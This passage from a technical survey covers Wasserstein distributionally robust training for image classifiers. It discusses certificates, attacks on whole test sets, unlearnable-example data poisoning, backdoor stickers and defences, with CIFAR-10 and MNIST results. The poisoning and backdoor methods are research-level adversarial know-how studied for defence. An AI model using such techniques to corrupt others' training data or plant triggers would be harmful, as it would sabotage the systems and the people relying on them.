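With a step size of 1/16, gradient ascent takes $a$ from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.375, then to 0.4375. Each step halves the distance to the best value, 0.5.

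### Why a high price makes the search easy

Gradient ascent works here because the objective has a single peak. The squared loss has a second derivative of 8 in $a$ and the penalty term has one of −16, so their sum curves downwards.

The same can hold for a network if its loss is smooth, meaning its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most some constant $L$ per unit of distance. The gradient of the penalty changes by $2\gamma$ per unit. If $\gamma$ is greater than $L/2$, the penalty's curvature outweighs the loss's everywhere, and gradient ascent finds the global maximum, which PGD is not guaranteed to do. The third step then uses the exact gradient of $\phi_\gamma$, and Sinha and colleagues proved that training approaches a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) at the same rate as ordinary training.

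ReLU networks, a common choice, have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite $L$ exists. Finding the worst perturbation for such networks is also NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues therefore used the exponential linear unit, a smooth alternative.

### What the certificate covers

For any price $\gamma$ and any $W_2$ radius $\varepsilon$, the worst-case risk around the true distribution $P$ is, with high probability, at most

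$$\gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i)+\text{sampling error}.$$

The first two terms are the dual bound for the training set. The third allows for the difference between the training set and $P$, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ if the loss is bounded.

In the original paper, Sinha and colleagues write the budget as $\rho$, which limits the average *squared* distance, so $\rho=\varepsilon^2$. For example, $\rho=0.01$ means a $W_2$ radius of 0.1.

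In the regression example, the average of $\phi_\gamma$ at $\gamma=8$ is 2.0. Leaving out sampling error, the certificate is $8\varepsilon^2+2$:

| $W_2$ radius $\varepsilon$ | Certificate at $\gamma=8$ | True worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

The certificate is valid at every radius but exact only at 0.5, the root-mean-square distance that the attacker moves inputs under this penalty.

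The sampling error term is a practical weakness of the bound because it depends on the complexity of the model. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this term may make the bound too large for security-critical use, and they left it out when they plotted their certificates. A developer can avoid it by computing the first two terms on a labelled test set, but the result then covers only shifts of that test set.

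The requirement that $\gamma$ exceed $L/2$ is a bigger obstacle. At the attacker's best point, the gradient of the penalty balances the gradient of the loss, so the input has moved a distance of $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2/(2\gamma)$. A larger $\gamma$ therefore means a shorter move. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) reports that upper bounds on how fast a standard network's output can change reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and that bounding $L$ is generally no easier. If the developer could show only that $L$ is at most a million, $\gamma$ would have to be above 500,000. A loss gradient of length 1 would then move an input by less than a millionth of a unit, and the network would in effect train on clean data.

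With a smaller transport penalty, the method still runs, but as a heuristic without the guarantee. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues used a penalty at which the objective was concave for 98% of the training examples. Their network had at least 99% clean accuracy. It withstood small perturbations better than networks trained with FGSM or PGD, but did worse against large ones.

### An attack on the whole test set

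Those tests used pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues built the first attack for the Wasserstein threat model in 2023. It applies the small-budget attack from the gradient approximation in many short steps, and after each step it projects the whole test set back within the budget.

The attack also needed a new loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, can keep rising after an image is misclassified, so an attack based on it wastes budget on images that are already wrong. The new loss is constant for those images. The table gives the average accuracy of CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench:

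| Budget | AutoAttack (pointwise) | $W_2$ attack, cross-entropy | $W_2$ attack, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 45.5% |
| $\ell_2$, 1/2 | 75.8% | 74.6% | 61.7% |

The $W_2$ attacker can make every change the pointwise attacker can, so the 61.3% reflects a poor search. The 45.5% comes from one attack method, so it could be too high for the same reason.

Bai and colleagues also derived a quick estimate of the lowest accuracy an attacker could cause. It takes at most about 1.5 seconds per 100 images, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. But it relies on an approximation meant for small budgets, and at a budget of 8/255 the supposed lower bound was above the measured accuracy of some networks.

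### Newer training methods

A natural next step is to train on the $W_2$ attack. This is awkward because the attack divides one budget among all the images, while training handles a small batch at a time. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* estimates each batch's share by comparing its gradients with those of a random 10% of the training set. The study applied this method to five robust RobustBench models for up to 20 passes through the original CIFAR-10 training images. In the results below, the budget is 8/255 and each cell gives accuracy before and after the extra training:

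| Extra data in the model's original training | Clean | Pointwise attack | $W_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2019 model) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| None (2024 model) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| External photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic images (first model) | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
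| 20 million synthetic images (second model) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

For all five models, accuracy under the $W_2$ attack rose and clean accuracy fell. The three models originally trained on extra data also became less robust to pointwise attacks, perhaps because the later training used only the original images. The gains may be somewhat overstated because training and testing used the same kind of 20-step attack, and because the table shows the best of several training settings for each model.

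Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues studied the search for perturbed inputs when the penalty for moving them is too small for the objective to have a single peak. Gradient ascent can then stop at a poor local maximum, and two inputs can end up at each other's best destinations. In one of their examples, inputs at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ moved to $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(-3.96,-2.00)$, for a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the destinations gives the same final points with a total of 28.0, so the original assignment used more of the attacker's budget than necessary.

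They proposed two remedies. One lets each input in a batch restart its search from any destination that another input has found. The other trains a second network to move the inputs, built so that swapping destinations between inputs can't reduce the total distance moved. The second method reached 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with 48.9% for training in the style of Sinha and colleagues and 50.3% for ordinary adversarial training. It took about three times as long as the Sinha-style training and about six times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

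This comparison supports the idea that better transport plans make training more effective. But it used only pointwise attacks, so it doesn't measure robustness to $W_2$ shifts. All the results are well below the 75.8% average for RobustBench models at the same budget. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues left out techniques that leading models use, and it is unclear how much their method would help when combined with them.

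### How large the ball should be

The obvious way to allow for sampling error is to make the ball around the training set large enough to contain $P$. However, in a bound that Bai and colleagues use, the distance between $N$ training examples and $P$ shrinks only at the rate $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072 and

$$50{,}000^{-1/3072}\approx 0.996.$$

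Going from one image to 50,000 therefore reduces the bound by less than half a percent. A ball large enough to satisfy the bound would probably let the attacker turn many images into examples of another class.

Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Liu and colleagues cite estimates of about 13 dimensions for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. Even with $d=26$, the 50,000 images reduce the bound by only about a third.

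Later results avoid the problem by requiring only that the worst-case risk over the ball be at least as high as the model's true risk, not that the ball contain $P$. For a fixed model, the average loss on $N$ examples typically differs from the true risk by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ adds roughly $\varepsilon$ times the gradient norm to the risk, so a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ can cover the difference in any number of dimensions. Bai and colleagues credit Rui Gao's 2022 work with a dimension-free guarantee for losses that change at a limited rate and data without heavy tails.

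*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off practitioners still face when choosing the radius of the Wasserstein ball. A radius with a proven guarantee may depend on unknown properties of $P$ and is often too large to be useful. Tuning the radius on validation data can work well, but the guarantee for $P$ no longer follows.

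Sampling error also causes *robust overfitting*, in which test accuracy under attack falls as training continues. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a Wasserstein method for 200 passes through the data, and its accuracy under PGD peaked at 53.2% but ended at 46.6%. To reduce this drop, they gave more weight to training examples with a high loss, within a limit set by the KL divergence. This raised the final accuracy to 48.6% but lowered the peak to 52.0%, so a developer who can save the network at its best point does better without the reweighting.

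The remedy's theorem guarantees nothing at these settings. It would require that about 900 balls of $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.016 be enough to cover every possible image, but even a flat square with sides of length 1 needs 1,024.

### Do real shifts lie in a small ball?

Ordinary image noise can exceed the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 5 of the 255 steps) to every value in an image moves it by an $\ell_2$ distance of about $0.02\sqrt{3072}=1.1$. This is more than twice the budget, although noise this weak rarely changes what a person sees.

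Other shifts are outside every ball, whatever its radius. A model that diagnoses a disease from scans might move from a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease to one where 12% do. The usual transport cost is infinite for any change of label, so the Wasserstein distance between the two hospitals is infinite even if their scanners are identical. Diagnostic criteria may also differ between the hospitals, or change within one hospital over a few years. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) bounds the extra risk from a $W_1$ shift, but its proof assumes that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same, which new diagnostic criteria would violate.

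Worst-case training might still help with shifts outside the ball, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues provide some evidence. They tested their CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two collections of new photographs, and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity:

| Training method | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Mildest corruption | Heaviest corruption |
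|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 87.1% | 83.1% | 91.5% | 68.4% |
| Pointwise adversarial | 90.1% | 80.3% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| Fixed price, gradient ascent | 90.1% | 80.3% | 76.2% | 87.1% | 69.7% |
| Shared destinations | 91.4% | 82.2% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 74.5% |
| Second network | 91.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 89.2% | 74.0% |

On the new photographs, ordinary training beat every robust method. Its accuracy also fell less from the original test set, by 6 points on CIFAR-10.1 compared with about 9 for the best robust model. Robust training helped only against the stronger corruptions. This is one study of small images, but it gives no reason to expect training against a Wasserstein ball to prepare a model for newly collected data.

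Long and colleagues used the ball after training, to adjust a model's stated uncertainty. In *conformal prediction*, a classifier returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, here 90%. The developer sets a threshold from the model's scores on a calibration set. To prepare for a shift, the developer can assume that no score moves by more than a fixed amount and raise the threshold by that amount. This assumption defines a $W_\infty$ ball around the distribution of scores, which are single numbers, rather than the distribution of images.

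An ImageNet classifier was calibrated on clean images and tested on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Without an adjustment, the predicted label sets contained the correct label 87% of the time under the mildest Gaussian noise and 50% under the heaviest. For the mildest motion blur, a $W_\infty$ budget of 0.008 (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised this coverage from 87% to 95%, while the typical set grew from about two labels to four. In 3% of trials, however, the threshold rose so far that every set contained all 1,000 labels. Coverage fell under heavier corruption for all the methods, because a fixed budget eventually becomes too small.

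The same study shows how hard it can be to guess which shifts matter. It predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later by assuming constant speed and direction. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference, since 90% of predictions fell within 23.9 metres of the vehicle's true position in one city and 23.7 metres in the other. Calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on turning ones reduced coverage from the intended 90% to 67%. A budget of 8 metres raised coverage to 92%, but the radius of the predicted region grew from 20 to 31 metres, which more than doubled its area.

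### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A common objection to Wasserstein balls is that training against them prepares a model for shifts that will never happen. The two-class Gaussian example shows how much worse the worst shift in a ball can be than a realistic one. Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions and a new sensor adds the same vector, of length 0.5 and random direction, to every input. Only about 0.05 of that length typically lies along $\mu$, the one direction that matters to the classifier, and the error stays at 2.3%. The worst shift in the $W_2$ ball of radius 0.5 raises it to 28.3%.

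Training against the worst shift in the ball isn't a flaw when a real attacker chooses the shift, because the attacker will look for the harmful direction. The objection to it is much stronger for natural shifts. If robust training lowers clean accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10, the developer gives up some of that accuracy to protect against an attacker who may not exist.

A developer who knows that natural shifts rarely move inputs along $\mu$ can choose a transport cost that multiplies distance in that direction by ten. The worst-case error at radius 0.5 then falls from 28.3% to 5.8%. But the new figure is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge, and a shift along $\mu$ can easily fall outside the new ball.

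Another reply is to restrict the shift to a few quantities that could plausibly change. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart and let the adversary alter only the pole's mass and length. Their second-network method kept the pole upright longest, on average, in every test environment, including ones with heavier or shorter poles than any in training. It also did best when gravity was stronger, although the adversary could not change gravity during training. Photographs have no such short list of physical quantities, so a developer would first need to model how lighting, weather or cameras change the pixels.

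## When one threat model reduces to another, and when defences carry over

A Wasserstein ball can also describe poisoned training data. Suppose a poisoner moves every training input by at most $\varepsilon$ and leaves the labels unchanged. The poisoned distribution $\hat P$ then lies in the $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the clean distribution $P$. A developer who trains on $\hat P$ and deploys on $P$ faces a distribution shift, and adversarial training is a defence against this kind of shift.

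### Small changes to every training input

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, built an early attack of this kind on deep networks and described it as the training-time counterpart of adversarial examples. They had in mind an organisation that must release data for peer assessment but doesn't want the recipient to build a working model from it. Their attack trains one network to produce noise while an imaginary victim model trains on the noisy images. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.032, or about 8/255, it reduced a small CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean test images from 77.3% to 28.8%.

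The victim classifiers had learned the noise, because they still predicted the correct label 95% of the time on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10 when Feng and colleagues gave them the noise without the images.

Test-time attacks can also generate the noise used to poison training data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) perturbed training images until an existing model misclassified them, but kept their correct labels. The perturbation adds features that the model associates with the wrong class, so training on these images resembles training on mislabelled ones. The perturbed images did more damage than those made by methods designed for poisoning.

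Researchers now call such data *unlearnable examples*. In much recent work, the "attacker" is someone who wants to stop companies from training on their photographs without permission.

### A bound with a two-line proof

*Better Safe Than Sorry* proves that adversarial training protects against this attacker. Write $R(\theta;P)$ for the standard risk on clean data and $R_\varepsilon(\theta;\hat P)$ for the adversarial risk on poisoned data. If $W_\infty(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon$, then every model satisfies

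$$R(\theta;P)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(\theta;\hat P).$$

The proof has two steps:

1. Distance is symmetric, so $P$ lies in the $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\hat P$.
2. The adversarial risk on $\hat P$ equals the highest standard risk of any distribution in that ball, so it is at least the risk on $P$.

Each clean input is within $\varepsilon$ of its poisoned version, so a model that is correct everywhere in the $\varepsilon$-ball around the poisoned input is also correct on the clean one. Adversarial training on the poisoned data minimises the worst-case loss over these balls, and the developer can do this without any clean data.

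The developer's $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the attacker's, in the same norm. If it is smaller, $P$ may lie outside the ball, and the guarantee may not hold. A larger $\varepsilon$ keeps the guarantee but makes the bound looser.

The Gaussian example in which $\mu$ has one coordinate of 1.6 and 900 of 0.04 illustrates the bound. A poisoner shifts every coordinate of every training input by 0.05 against the input's label, so the class centre's coordinates become 1.55 and −0.01. The averaging learner's clean error rises from 2.3% to 9.0%. The most robust linear classifier for the poisoned data, at the same budget of 0.05, ignores the 900 small coordinates. Its clean error is 5.5%, which is below its adversarial risk of 6.7% on the poisoned data, as the theorem guarantees.

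### The CIFAR-10 experiment

*Better Safe Than Sorry* tested the defence with a ResNet-18 network, six attacks and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for both sides. The table gives accuracy on clean test images:

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Noise from Feng and colleagues' method | 15.8% | 82.8% |
| Each image perturbed towards another class | 15.7% | 84.2% |
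| Each image perturbed towards its own class | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| One pattern per class, towards another class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| One pattern per class, towards its own class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

The random patterns took about six seconds to generate and required no model, while Feng and colleagues' method took more than five days. Both made ordinary training nearly useless. A network will apparently rely on any pattern that predicts the label perfectly, even when the images still contain everything it would normally learn from.

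Training on randomly perturbed images, without searching for the worst perturbation, helped very little and left accuracy under the six attacks between 10.5% and 63.4%.

These results come from single runs, but the differences are far too large to be chance. When nobody has poisoned the data, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. A developer with a small set of trusted test images could avoid this loss by training normally at first, because they would easily notice a fall to 10% accuracy and could then switch to adversarial training.

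The condition on the budget is sufficient but not always necessary. In another test, where the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5, the developer's best budget was between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) also found that poisons became ineffective as the developer's budget grew, and that they were fragile even when that budget was smaller than the attacker's.

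### Attacks designed to survive adversarial training

Attackers responded by taking adversarial training into account. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) computed noise against a model undergoing adversarial training. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, tried to entangle the features of different classes so that the data would be less useful for any kind of training. With both budgets at 8/255, they lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31 percentage points, as much as discarding 83% of the training data would.

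Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, compared these attacks with a new one of their own, which makes the features of images in the same class as similar as possible. Every attacker had a budget of 8/255, and the columns give the developer's budget:

| Training data | None | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
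| Robust unlearnable examples | 22.9% | 30.6% | 39.5% | 81.9% | 86.0% |
| Entangled features | 92.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues' attack | 10.0% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 70.6% |

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) describes robust unlearnable examples as defeating adversarial training. The table supports a narrower conclusion, since that attack does great damage when the developer's budget is half the attacker's but none when the budgets match. The other two attacks are harmful even at equal budgets. Entangled features lower accuracy by 9.4 percentage points at 8/255, although they hardly affect ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues' attack lowers it by 14.5 points, far less than the 84.5 points lost under ordinary training. Most of the ten attacks in the comparison left accuracy within three points of the clean result at 8/255.

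Some papers report larger effects. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, 21.5 points below ordinary training on the original images. Part of that gap is the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports accuracy often close to random guessing under a range of defences, including adversarial training. Such a result is relevant to the theorem only if the developer's budget was at least as large as the attacker's, and the table shows how much that matters.

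None of this contradicts the theorem, which limits clean risk by the adversarial risk on *poisoned* data. The attacker can raise that adversarial risk. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model with the lowest adversarial risk on $\hat P$. Any point within $\varepsilon$ of a poisoned input is within $2\varepsilon$ of the original, so for every model $\theta$,

$$R(\hat\theta;P)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;\hat P)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(\theta;\hat P)\ \le\ R_{2\varepsilon}(\theta;P).$$

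The guarantee against the worst poisoner is therefore only as good as the best adversarial risk at twice the perturbation budget. For a CIFAR-10 attacker at 8/255, it depends on robustness at 16/255, and even at 8/255 the best networks misclassify about a quarter of attacked images. The theorem does not guarantee 85% accuracy, and the high figures in the first experiment came partly from attacks that left the poisoned images easy to classify robustly.

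Whether a defence carries over also depends on the norm. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) notes that *one-pixel shortcuts*, which alter a single pixel in each image, are more resistant to adversarial training. A large change to one pixel lies outside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The bound also does not cover robustness at test time. In the Gaussian example with 900 small coordinates, suppose the poisoner shifts every coordinate by 0.05 *towards* the label, which raises the small ones from 0.04 to 0.09. Adversarial training at 0.05 cancels the shift and recovers the classifier $\mathrm{sign}(\mu^\top x)$. This classifier has the lowest possible clean error, 2.3%, but its adversarial risk is 14.5%, compared with 6.1% for the most robust classifier. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial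 Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, proved a general version of this result and showed that a training budget of $2\varepsilon$ restores a guarantee at $\varepsilon$. In practice, they recommend about $1.5\varepsilon$ to $1.75\varepsilon$. On real images, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 so that an adversarially trained model had over 90% robust accuracy on its training data and under 1% on test data.

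### The same budget at different stages

In the original two-class Gaussian example, a test-time attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 raises the error from 2.3% to 6.7%. A poisoner who can move every training input by 0.5 does much less harm. If the poisoner adds $y_iv$ to each input, with $\|v\|_2=0.5$, the averaging learner's estimate of $\mu$ becomes $\mu+v$.

To do the most damage, the poisoner tilts this vector as far from $\mu$ as possible. The largest angle $\varphi$ satisfies $\sin\varphi = 0.5/2$, so $\cos\varphi=0.968$. The typical distance from a clean input to the tilted boundary is then $2\cos\varphi = 1.94$, and the clean error is

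$$\Phi(-1.94)=2.6\%.$$

A test-time attacker moves each input directly towards the boundary, reducing its distance to the boundary by the full 0.5. The poisoner can only rotate the boundary, and a small rotation from the best position reduces that distance by only 0.06.

The comparison changes with larger budgets:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Poisoned training inputs | Perturbed test inputs |
|---|---|---|
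| 0.5 | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| 1.9 | 26.6% | 46.0% |
| 2.1 | 97.7% | 54.0% |

Once the budget exceeds 2, the poisoner can move the average past the origin and reverse the classifier, which then misclassifies almost every input. By then, most training inputs are on the other class's side of the boundary, so they no longer look like the class they are labelled as.

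With many weak coordinates, a tiny change to each can be enough for this. If $\mu$ spreads its length of 2 evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each is 0.02. A poisoner who can change every coordinate by 0.05 moves each one to −0.03 and causes a clean error of 97.7%. Adversarial training at 0.05 can't restore a linear classifier's accuracy here, because no coordinate of the poisoned data has a signal larger than the budget, and the bound it gives on the clean error is 50%. Image classifiers also combine thousands of pixels, but they evidently have some stronger features, since adversarial training recovered most of their accuracy.

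### A few examples moved far

Many poisoners change only a small part of the training data, but by a large amount. This total variation contamination can take the data outside every useful $W_\infty$ ball, and a single wrong label makes the $W_\infty$ distance infinite. Suppose the attacker in the two-class example moves 1% of the training inputs by 50 units each. The average movement is 0.5, so the averaging learner again has at most a 2.6% error. But the $W_\infty$ distance is 50, so applying the theorem would require adversarial training with a budget of 50 on two classes whose centres are 4 apart.

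A backdoor trigger is usually a large change to a few pixels of a few images. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made such backdoors stronger. They added a small sticker to training images from one class, without changing any labels, until 5% of the training set carried it. They measured how often the sticker made the model assign other test images to that class. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 64.1% with ordinary training to 99.9% with adversarial training. On ImageNet it rose from 3.9% to 65.4%, and on MNIST from 17.2% to 67.2%.

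Certified training had the same effect. One such method, which proves bounds on the network's outputs, raised the backdoor success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%.

Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns and rely on strong ones, such as a sticker that always comes with the same label. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of the paper questioned the broader framing and preferred to describe the finding as a difference in the features that robust models use. This narrower wording seems better supported, because the size of the effect depends on the trigger and on the kind of adversarial training.

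Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the trigger and the perturbations used in training. With a small checkerboard patch as the trigger and an $\ell_\infty$ training budget of 12/255, the backdoor still worked every time on CIFAR-10. At 16/255 it almost never worked, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Training against small movements of pixels, instead of changes to their values, distorted the patch enough to reduce the success rate to 3.0%, with 84.2% clean accuracy. When the trigger was a faint cartoon image blended into the whole picture, $\ell_\infty$ training at 4/255 reduced the success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%.

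Since a developer doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of perturbation. Across seven backdoor attacks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* gives another example of how much the shape of the ball matters. Its images stack a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half is enough to identify the class. When the digits were random, accuracy fell to about 49%, both for ordinary networks, which relied only on the digit, and for networks trained against an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 over the whole image. Training against arbitrary changes to the digit and none to the photograph raised accuracy to about 90%, but the developer had to know which half was misleading.

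Another approach keeps the min-max form of adversarial training but changes the attacker inside it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) simulates a poisoner during training and trains the model to classify both the poison and the poisoner's targets correctly. It reports a stronger defence than ordinary adversarial training, with a smaller loss of accuracy. Without such changes, a poisoner can still control an adversarially trained model's answer on one chosen input. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents clean-label attacks that do this by altering a small fraction of the training data.

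Adversarial training may make backdoors easier to remove. One repair method reconstructs likely triggers from the trained model and retrains the model to ignore them. In tests by Weng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this method reduced a complex trigger's success rate to 39.3% in an ordinarily trained model and to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The poisoned examples had wrong labels in the first case and correct labels in the second, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

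### A $W_1$ ball for poisoned data

A poisoner does the same damage to the averaging learner by moving every input by 0.5 as by moving 1% of them by 50, because only the average movement matters. The $W_1$ distance also measures average movement. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (Farokhi, 2020) uses it to extend the symmetry argument to attacks that move a few examples far.

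Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the training data comes from a distribution $Q$ chosen by the attacker and the rest from $P$. The mixture's distance from $P$ is then at most $\eta\,W_1(P,Q)$. Farokhi adds an allowance for sampling error to get a radius $\rho$, and proves that with high probability $P$ lies within $\rho$ of the training set. If the loss changes by at most $L(\theta)$ per unit of distance, the risk on clean data is at most

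$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\rho\,L(\theta).$$

The developer can minimise this sum directly. In the regression models that Farokhi studied, the second term is a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The distance is measured over inputs and labels together, so changing a label increases it by a finite amount.

The radius depends on how far away the attacker's data are, which the developer usually doesn't know. If the attacker can place examples arbitrarily far away, no finite radius is enough. Discarding outliers limits this distance. In the 100-dimensional version of the example, if the developer discards inputs longer than 13, no two remaining inputs are more than 26 apart, so poisoning 1% of the data adds at most about 0.26 to the radius. Sampling error is harder to control, because its allowance in Farokhi's bound shrinks very slowly as the sample grows when the data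 have many dimensions, as it did for CIFAR-10 images.

### One geometric source for both attacks

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) derives both test-time attacks and poisoning attacks from *concentration of measure*. In many high-dimensional spaces, this property means that almost every point is close to any set that isn't extremely small.

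For test inputs, the set in question is the region where the classifier is wrong. In the two-class example, each class is a standard Gaussian cloud. Of all regions containing 2.3% of a cloud, a half-space has the smallest share of the cloud within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Any classifier that is wrong on 2.3% of each class therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 6.7% at $\varepsilon=0.5$. At $\varepsilon=3$ the risk is at least 84%, even though this distance is small compared with the length of a typical input, which is about 100 in 10,000 dimensions.

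For poisoning, the whole training set is a single point, and the distance between two training sets is the number of examples in which they differ. Suppose a repeatable training algorithm makes a certain mistake, such as misclassifying one particular input, on a fraction $p$ of clean training sets of size $m$. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard concentration result, implies that all but a fraction $p$ of training sets are within

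$$\sqrt{2m\ln(1/p)}$$

replacements of one that causes the mistake. With 10,000 examples and $p=1\%$, that is 304 replacements, or about 3% of the data. With a million examples it is 3,035, or 0.3%. The replacements can all be correctly labelled, because the attacker only swaps one ordinary training set for another.

This result helps a poisoner cause mistakes that already happen occasionally by chance. It is little help in raising the averaging learner's overall error above 10%, because that essentially never happens with 10,000 clean examples. It also shows only that harmful replacements exist, and finding them can be much harder. The test-time result depends on how the inputs are distributed, and real images may be less concentrated than Gaussian clouds.

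### Does it matter who moves last?

Comparing the usual game with one in which the attacker commits first and the developer responds shows how much a test-time attacker gains from seeing the finished model.

In the two-class example, the attacker gains nothing by moving last. If the attacker announces in advance that every input will move 0.5 towards the other class, the centres will be 1.5 from the boundary instead of 2. Even a developer who knows this can't get the error below $\Phi(-1.5)$, or 6.7%, which is also the error when the attacker moves last.

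With three classes, the order can matter. For example, three equally likely inputs, one from each class, could lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9. If $\varepsilon=1$, the attacker can move any two of them to the midpoint between them, but cannot move all three to the same point.

- If the attacker moves last, a fixed classifier can protect only one input. Protecting two would require two different answers at the midpoint between them. The error is 67%.
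- If the attacker commits first to a fixed move for each input, at most two inputs can end up in the same place. The developer gets one of those two and the third input right, so the error is 33%.
- If both sides may use randomness, the error is 50% in either order. The classifier tosses a coin between the two possible classes near each midpoint, and the attacker sends each input to one of its two midpoints at random.

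Moving last gives an advantage of 33 percentage points when both sides use fixed strategies, but no advantage when both can randomise. *Randomization Matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that the game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies when the attacker is penalised for perturbing inputs, and that under mild conditions a random mixture of classifiers can beat any single classifier. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proved that when both sides can randomise, the best achievable risk is the same whichever side moves first.

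These theorems assume that the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the coin toss, so the system must randomise again for each prediction. In the triangle example, an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly succeeds after two attempts on average. The theorems also assume that each side can find its best strategy, which deep-learning methods only approximate.

With unlearnable examples, the order of moves is reversed in practice. The owner has to publish the images first, and *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* points out that they can't be changed afterwards. Anyone who suspects the noise can then choose a defence against it. Zhu and colleagues tested heavy JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, on CIFAR-10 training images altered by eight attacks. Accuracy recovered to between 80.8% and 83.1% for all eight, including their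 own attack, which had reduced it to 10.0%. The same compression lowered accuracy on clean data by about 12 percentage points, from 94.5% to 82.7%.

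## Attackers who corrupt training data and also shift test data

Some attackers corrupt the training data and also shift the test data, as in a backdoor attack. Using one large Wasserstein ball around the training set to cover both changes works badly if the training data contain even a few extreme outliers.

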